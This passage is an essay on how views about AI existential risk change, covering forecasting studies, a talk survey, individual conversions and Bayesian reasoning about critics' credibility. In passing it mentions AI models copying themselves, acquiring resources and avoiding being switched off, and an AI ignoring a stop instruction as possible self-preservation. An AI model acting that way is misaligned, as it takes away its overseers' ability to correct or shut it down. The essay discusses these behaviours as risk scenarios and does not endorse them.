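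Several of the skeptics were also closer to the concerned group than one would guess from the numbers. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

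One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who believes this may support much of the same research and regulation as an insider. Close study could therefore turn a critic into an ally without leading them to predict a catastrophe this century.

### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's mind on the main dispute. They turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions to be answered quickly and 4 to be answered at greater length. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the answer were yes.

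A good crux is a question whose answer two people expect to bring their views closer together. In an example by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%. They will therefore agree almost completely in 2030, when they can see whether it did.

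The real participants found nothing like this. Their best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. METR is a nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The researchers illustrated the question's effect with a typical pair, called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
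|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To combine their two forecasts of a yes, the researchers converted them to odds and took the geometric mean, which gives about 22%. The gap they should expect after the answer is therefore

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

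or roughly one percentage point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%.

A yes would make Blake and Yael disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They expect to agree more only because the answer will probably be no, which would reassure Yael a little. Unlike Alice and Bob, they disagree about what the evidence would mean. Another skeptic explained that models might only barely have these abilities, and that discovering them would lead people to work harder on safeguards.

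Someone who starts with an estimate near zero also can't expect to raise it much. If your estimate is 0.1%, you can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance that you'll raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a low estimate must therefore expect to find no alarming evidence, or think that such evidence wouldn't mean much.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from their own side. The most informative question for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried. If at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the skeptics' median wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means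 that whom people trust affects which evidence reaches them.

Participants may not have known what would change their estimates, either. Concerned forecasters often said that particular new policies would make little difference, but several then lowered their estimates because of government and public reactions that spring.

### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's Harvard talk on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

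People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the table uses the midpoint of each range to calculate the average change. It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
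|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So an hour with a good speaker changed newcomers' estimates more than eight weeks changed the skeptical forecasters'. But few of the newcomers were critics to begin with. They had chosen to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already about 50%. The shift therefore may not show critics being converted, even though the same people answered before and after.

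Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 didn't complete the second, and some of them may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the paper, so he was reporting on his own persuasiveness. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether any changes in opinion had lasted.

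The experts' drop comes from only two people, too few to mean much. More interestingly, familiarity made no clear difference before the talk, although the self-described experts should have arrived more worried than the newcomers if study steadily converted people. This may be because newcomers who weren't worried had stayed at home. By the end of the evening, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates.

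### Which side has predicted AI better?

Events may persuade the two groups even if they don't persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups' forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

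| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A reader who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now trust the experts more. The Olympiad result alone would raise that reader's confidence in the experts from 50% to 79%, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79.

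But the experts may expect all technology to move quickly. They were also more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules, such as assuming no change or a continuation of the current trend.

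The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whom to believe about existential risk, but it found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. A reader therefore can't settle the main dispute by following the people with the best records. The AI results weaken one reason for skepticism, the belief that very capable AI is far away, but not the others.

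### Four people who became more worried

Individual histories show more than averages do about what changes people's minds. They are also easier to misread, because a famous critic's conversion gets wide attention while a critic who looks again and finds nothing new has little to announce.

Karnofsky is the best example of an outside critic who became an insider. In 2012, while running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long explanation of why he wouldn't recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organization, then called the Singularity Institute. He argued that developers could build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. Such a system might be very intelligent without pursuing any goal in the world. The institute's supporters took the essay seriously and replied at length.

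By 2016, Holden Karnofsky counted AI risk among three important subjects on which he had changed his mind. He had come to think that no established academic field had the relevant expertise, so no group of experts had a good answer to the worry. He therefore saw the shortage of good outside rebuttals as part of the argument for taking the risk seriously. He went on to direct large amounts of Open Philanthropy's money to AI safety, wrote the essays that the skeptical forecasters had to read, and later joined Anthropic.

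Arguments clearly influenced Karnofsky, but his social circle may have too. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. He had announced his change of mind before that disclosure, so his friends may have persuaded him, or he may have befriended people who already shared his interests. Regardless of his friendships, his tool objection is weaker now because companies sell AI agents that act on their own.

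Evidence changed Yoshua Bengio's mind more than argument did. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had known about the worry for years, and in 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. But he expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. Because of ChatGPT, he came to believe it might take only a few years or decades, and in 2023 he began to warn publicly about losing control of AI. He has also written that he and other AI researchers have psychological reasons not to consider that their own work might be harmful. If he is right, some experts avoid the argument because it is uncomfortable, and their lack of concern is little evidence of its quality.

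Bengio can be roughly compared with his two fellow prizewinners, Hinton and LeCun, who had similar careers and saw the same progress. Hinton became worried at about the same time as Bengio, but LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, kept calling such fears mistaken. He didn't expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence, so a better chatbot didn't worry him. As with Blake and Yael, people with different assumptions drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

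Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing researcher who also wrote a popular online textbook on neural networks, came to share the worry but not the usual argument for it. In a 2025 essay, he argued that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, for instance by making it easy to discover devastating new weapons. Even an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would therefore be dangerous. Solving alignment might even make things worse, because it would make powerful AI more useful and so speed up its development. The essay relies mostly on reasoning about science and technology, so he seems to have been persuaded mainly by argument. His conclusion is similar to that of the basic case, but it doesn't depend on the second step, that the AI systems' own goals will be bad.

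In the most recent case, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about timing. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Long before this, Patel had interviewed Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith at length, so the most likely cause is evidence rather than exposure to the arguments or the people making them.

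The adversarial collaboration had asked about evidence of this kind. One of its quick questions was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, and neither group thought it would matter much. If it happened, the median skeptic's estimate would have risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would have been 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't.

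These answers don't contradict Patel's. He changed his mind about when AI will arrive. Someone can expect superintelligence by 2030 and still think it will be easy to control. Mathematics has raised the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, but the skeptical forecasters mostly accepted that premise already.

### People who studied the case and stayed skeptical

Hanson has had more time with the arguments than almost any other critic. He debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, and in 2023 he was still arguing against the worry. By then he was saying that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. He argued that our descendants, whether people or machines, will probably have values we would find strange. AI has come much faster than he expected, but neither that nor any experiment can refute his argument, because it is partly a moral view about which successors we should mind having.

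Thorstad, who gave the lowest risk estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, spent three years at an institute sympathetic to concerns about AI risk. His case suggests that close study and sympathetic colleagues are not always enough to convert a critic.

Others, including Turner and Sevilla, moved away from the case as they learned more. Turner seems to have done so mainly because of arguments about how training works. Barnett moved further, but it is harder to attribute his change to arguments alone because he now has a company that depends on faster automation.

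These histories can't show how often close study converts critics, because nobody has a list of all the capable people who looked into the subject. They suggest that what changes people's minds depends on the question. Evidence about AI's abilities has changed minds about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Arguments have changed minds in both directions about what its goals will be like. People mostly seem to keep the values they started with when judging whether a future run by AI would be bad.

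### What a shortage of rebuttals would mean

Whether study converts people affects how much a reader should learn from the small number of good outside rebuttals. Suppose 20 capable outsiders study the case closely, and each has a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is sound and an 80% chance if it is unsound. If everyone who rejects it writes a rebuttal, we should expect about 4 rebuttals of a sound case and 16 of an unsound one. Finding only four would be very strong evidence that the case is sound, since study would have converted most of the people able to refute it.

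Now suppose that nine in ten of those who would reject the case lose interest before they write anything, as Trammell's account of early leavers would predict. We should then expect, on average, 0.4 rebuttals if the case is sound and 1.6 if it isn't. The chance of finding exactly one is 27% if the case is sound and 33% if it isn't, so a single rebuttal is almost no evidence either way. Even finding none would be only about 3.5 times as likely if the case is sound as if it isn't.

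Karnofsky's history fits the first version. He wrote one of the best outside critiques, kept thinking about it and changed sides, so the supply of rebuttals shrank for a reason that supports the case. The adversarial collaboration fits neither version very well. Its skeptics were paid for their time and stayed to the end, which removes much of the filter, but they still weren't persuaded.

Rosenberg and colleagues warn that readers concerned about AI risk may be disappointed to find few specific refutations in the skeptics' comments, and many reminders that the distant future is hard to predict. Someone who distrusts all long chains of reasoning about the future can study the case for 80 hours, understand it, and reject it without identifying a specific error for insiders to answer.

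## How should a reader weigh a criticism by who wrote it?

Few readers can spend 80 hours on the case for AI risk, as the skeptical forecasters did. Most have to accept or reject some criticisms without fully checking them, so they may want to know whether a critic works in AI safety or owns a company that the argument threatens.

Some people think a reader shouldn't weigh a criticism by who wrote it, because judging a claim by where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Grace's complaint that "goal-directed" shifts its meaning would be just as good if an AI company's lobbyist had thought of it. *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant*, a 2025 LessWrong post, makes an extreme version of this argument. A commenter had pointed out a mathematical mistake in an earlier post by the same author, who argues that the correction would have been worth just as much if a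 program typing random characters had produced it by chance.

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly uses the example of Cebes, a character from Plato who hears Socrates argue that people have immortal souls. Suppose Cebes is sure that they don't. If he rejects the argument only because he dislikes its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But his disbelief might make him examine the argument so closely that he notices a word changing its meaning. That objection is as strong as if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

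### What a reader can ignore after understanding the argument

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why authorship can stop mattering. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks and gives no reasons, it makes sense to believe Barry and doubt Charles. But suppose both then present equally good technical cases, and their references check out. Barry now has at most a small advantage. In symbols,

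P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

An expert's opinion is evidence that good arguments exist, but someone who has understood the arguments no longer needs that evidence. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, compares this to car insurance. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers tend to drive recklessly. If an insurer could observe exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from the driver's age.

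Kelly also doubts that the number of people on each side matters to someone who has studied the arguments. He imagines a tyrant who kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors all agree, but the arguments are as strong or weak as before. In a milder version, everyone who studies the question happens to find the same side more convincing. A student who has carefully considered all the arguments has no more reason to join that side than she would if opinion were evenly divided.

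Both writers assume a reader who can judge the arguments. Yudkowsky admits that someone who can't follow a technical case has to rely on the speaker's authority. He adds that a good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, which a listener can't discover from the supporting evidence alone. Hanson commented that the problem is common, because people often publish only a small part of what convinced them. Seventeen years later, another commenter warned that audiences often think they understand a technical argument when they don't, and that a single flaw they overlook can ruin it.

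Even the post about random characters says that a reader who isn't sure whether a criticism is correct should consider who wrote it. Several people who replied pointed out that checking a criticism takes much more work than writing one.

How much a criticism tells a reader depends partly on the critic's habits. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay on filtered evidence, on Read the Sequences, a speaker reports that three flips of a coin came up heads. That report could suggest a bias toward heads or toward tails, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Likewise, "this step is weak" is more informative from someone who rarely says it.

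### Why an insider's admission is strong evidence

Courts have long relied on a version of this idea. They usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a witness or document repeats. But US federal courts make an exception for some statements against the speaker's own interest, which can include confessing to a crime or a debt. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must be one that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it (Tenth Circuit, 2015). The version published by New Jersey Courts also covers statements against a person's "social interest", which is closer to what an insider risks. Cremer and Kemp, for example, said they lost friends and collaborators.

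Ordinary listeners reason in a similar way. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) summarize research showing that people expect speakers to argue for their own interests. Listeners judge a speaker who argues against self-interest more trustworthy, and that speaker's message more valid. When a speaker takes the expected side, listeners can't tell whether the speaker believes the argument or is making it only for personal gain.

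This research describes how people react but doesn't establish whether they are right to react that way. An invented example shows when they are. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a step in the case for AI risk has a particular flaw. An insider would admit the flaw 30% of the time if it were real and 3% of the time if it weren't. A committed opponent would allege it 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't.

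| Who raises the flaw | If it is real | If it isn't | Effect on the odds that it is real | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.3 | 0.03 | × 10 | 71% |
| Opponent | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 2 | 33% |

The fourth column is the likelihood ratio, which is the second column divided by the third. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The insider's admission raises those odds to 10 to 4, and the opponent's allegation raises them to 2 to 4. The opponent mentions far more real flaws than the insider does, but also alleges so many false ones that the reader learns less from each allegation.

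A reader who can't check an objection therefore learns most when an opponent alleges a specific flaw and an insider concedes it. titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 timeline model, which Lifland partly accepted, is close to this case, although titotal is partly an insider. With the invented numbers, and assuming Lifland judged the matter for himself, the odds that the flaw is real rise from 1:4 to 20:4, or from 20% to 83%. If he had rejected the criticism, readers would have learned much less, since many authors would defend their model whether or not it was flawed.

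An admission supports only what the speaker admits. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered confessions that mix damaging and harmless remarks. It held that the damaging remarks don't make the others more believable, because an effective way to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth". The same reasoning applies to Grace, even if nobody suspects her of lying. Her sixteen objections deserve attention partly because she is worried about AI, but her candor about them is no reason to agree that the risk is still "a reasonable concern".

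### Why an insider's silence is weak evidence

Readers also want to know whether the argument has a fatal flaw that nobody has mentioned. Yudkowsky's essay describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but leaves out anything that would hurt the sale. In a discussion of the Read the Sequences essay, Yudkowsky suggested that a listener should grow more confident with each good sign the arguer mentions, then much less confident when the arguer stops, because no more good signs are coming. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer before the first sign. The listener would then learn almost nothing from the silence, because the arguer never had a chance to speak.

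By the same reasoning, when a critic searches for a fatal flaw and doesn't report one, that is some evidence that there is none. How much depends on how often the critic would miss it or keep quiet about it. Suppose insiders would miss or play down a fatal flaw 70% of the time, and a motivated opponent would miss it 40% of the time. Suppose also that false alarms don't survive checking, so if there is no fatal flaw, nobody ends up reporting one. The odds that the argument has no fatal flaw are then multiplied by

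1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 if insiders find nothing, and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 if the opponent finds nothing

A reader who began 50% confident that the argument has no fatal flaw would be 59% confident if the insiders searched and found nothing, and 71% confident if the opponent did. This assumes the opponent would find a fatal flaw 60% of the time, rather than the 80% used above, because a flaw that has survived years of debate is probably hard to find. An insider's failure to find a flaw is therefore the least reassuring, even though an insider's admission of one is the most convincing.

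Some evidence suggests that opponents miss fewer flaws. Kelly cites experiments in which people were much better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieved the conclusion. In a study of opinions about the death penalty, people looked hardest for problems in research that contradicted their views, and the problems they found were mostly real. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), which discusses Kelly's view, calls this habit selective scrutiny. These results don't show whether the right figures for AI risk are anything like 70% and 40%.

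Opponents can also weaken an argument by thinking of another explanation for the evidence, even if they find no mistake in the argument. Kelly's example is the theory that God designed living things, which once seemed the only good explanation for how well animals suit their surroundings. When Darwin offered another, the evidence for design became weaker, even for someone with no reason to prefer Darwin's theory. Similarly, when an AI system ignores an instruction to stop, its behavior may look like good evidence of self-preservation until somebody suggests an ordinary software fault.

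The early lack of objections to the case for AI risk was poor evidence that the case was sound, because few people had looked for any. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that nobody should have been very confident in the early or mid-2000s that AI would improve suddenly, because the people who predicted a sudden jump hadn't yet addressed many possible arguments for gradual progress. When others later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to them.

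Skeptics who leave before they understand the argument haven't searched it for flaws, so their silence shouldn't change the odds that it is right. In his essay, Yudkowsky recommends listening to creationists for five minutes before trusting the theory of natural selection, because they have a strong motive to find its flaws and still argue badly against it. This test works only if the listener hears the best opponents available, such as Thorstad rather than Pinker on AI risk.

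### How the numbers can mislead

The insider's admission was strong evidence because insiders hardly ever admitted flaws that weren't there. But mild criticism can make an insider look thoughtful, and the effective altruism contest paid for it. If insiders would raise a false objection 15% of the time instead of 3%, the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2, and their admissions are no stronger evidence than the opponent's allegations.

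Courts have the same difficulty. The Third Circuit (1981), another federal appeals court, repeated the rule-writing committee's warning that whether a statement is really against someone's interest depends on the circumstances. The committee urged special caution when a suspect in custody confesses and also accuses someone else. Such a suspect may be hoping for a lighter sentence.

It isn't obvious which criticisms are hard for an insider to make. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that organizations accept sweeping criticism of their whole outlook more readily than specific criticism. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, he recalled expecting someone to argue the reverse, that they accept specific criticism to fend off the sweeping kind. Mowshowitz came close to arguing this in his essay on the contest. A reader can instead ask who would be upset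 by the criticism. Hardly anyone is embarrassed if an insider says that the field uses vague concepts. But when Turner called his own neglect of a known problem "a serious error", he was criticizing work on which he had spent thousands of hours.

Outsiders can have stakes too. Barnett and colleagues run a company that many insiders want to stop, so they would probably argue against the case for AI risk whether or not it was sound. If they would allege a given flaw 80% of the time when it is real and 70% of the time when it isn't, the allegation multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by only 1.14. *The Bottom Line*, another essay by Yudkowsky, goes further, arguing that a hired arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid the most. The facts the arguer cites can still be good evidence, so the objection by Barnett and colleagues that no data could refute the theory is worth checking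 even if their overall verdict is weak evidence.

Opponents also make admissions, and an admission deserves extra weight whichever side makes it. Thorstad gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. That concession helped the side Thorstad was arguing against, so it deserves more weight than his low estimates for the later premises.

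A reader can easily count the same evidence twice. In an example from *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a sprinkler runs for part of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery. The chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9% if you know only that it is night, and 90% if you know that the sprinkler is on. Also knowing that it is night leaves the chance at 90%, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Similarly, if one insider's admission of a flaw multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by 10, three independent admissions multiply them by 1,000. If two of the insiders are repeating what the first one told them, the three admissions together multiply the odds by only 10.

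Silence from insiders is also stronger evidence when they searched independently. If ten of them searched this way and reported no fatal flaw, the odds that there is none would rise by a factor of about 35. If a shared assumption meant they would either all find the flaw or all miss it, the factor would be 1.4, the same as for one insider.

### Discounting for the history of a debate

Kelly returns to the genetic fallacy at the end of his paper on Cebes. He describes someone who adopted a view for poor reasons and has since found better ones. Such a person may think the belief's origin no longer matters because only their present reasons count, but Kelly replies that this reasoning "proceeds too quickly". People look harder for problems in the evidence against their beliefs than in the evidence for them. After some years, the arguments they know are a biased sample, even if they weigh each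 one fairly.

Kelly compares scrutinizing evidence unevenly to hearing about a man named Leopold from a single acquaintance who passes on everything bad about him and nothing good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn that the acquaintance has been leaving out the good, and then you should be less sure. Kelly thinks people who know they scrutinize evidence unevenly should likewise be less confident in their old beliefs.

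Suppose there are twenty equally strong considerations about a view, ten for it and ten against. Believers search harder for support, so they find eight of the ten for it but only two of the ten against. Anyone who compares eight with two will think the view is well supported. Someone who knew that believers find 80% of the considerations for the view and 20% of those against could divide 8 by 0.8 and 2 by 0.2 and see that each side has ten. Nobody knows these rates for AI risk, so a reader can tell which way to adjust but not how far.

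Kelly is writing about individuals, but the same bias can build up in a community. Garfinkel's "justification drift", in which people stay just as interested in AI while their reasons change, closely resembles the history Kelly describes. That history gives readers reason to suspect that some arguments on the other side are missing, but it doesn't weaken any particular argument, which is why Kelly can defend both this discount and Cebes's objection.

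Kelly's paper on disagreement suggests where those arguments might come from. Kelly thinks people should in principle be able to appreciate the case for a view that nobody holds, but they usually give such a view too little attention, and people who actually hold it help others overcome their blind spots. He left open whether a thoughtful person's opinion is itself evidence for someone who already knows the arguments. Kelly (2010) later concluded, in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, that people should weigh the original evidence together with how others judge it. He rejected the simpler rule of splitting the difference because one side may have judged the evidence correctly and the other badly.

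Skeptics can also keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it. Someone might have dismissed AI risk twenty years ago because they thought machines would never be very capable, and dismiss it now because they think people will keep capable machines under control. On Kelly's view, that person should be less confident too.
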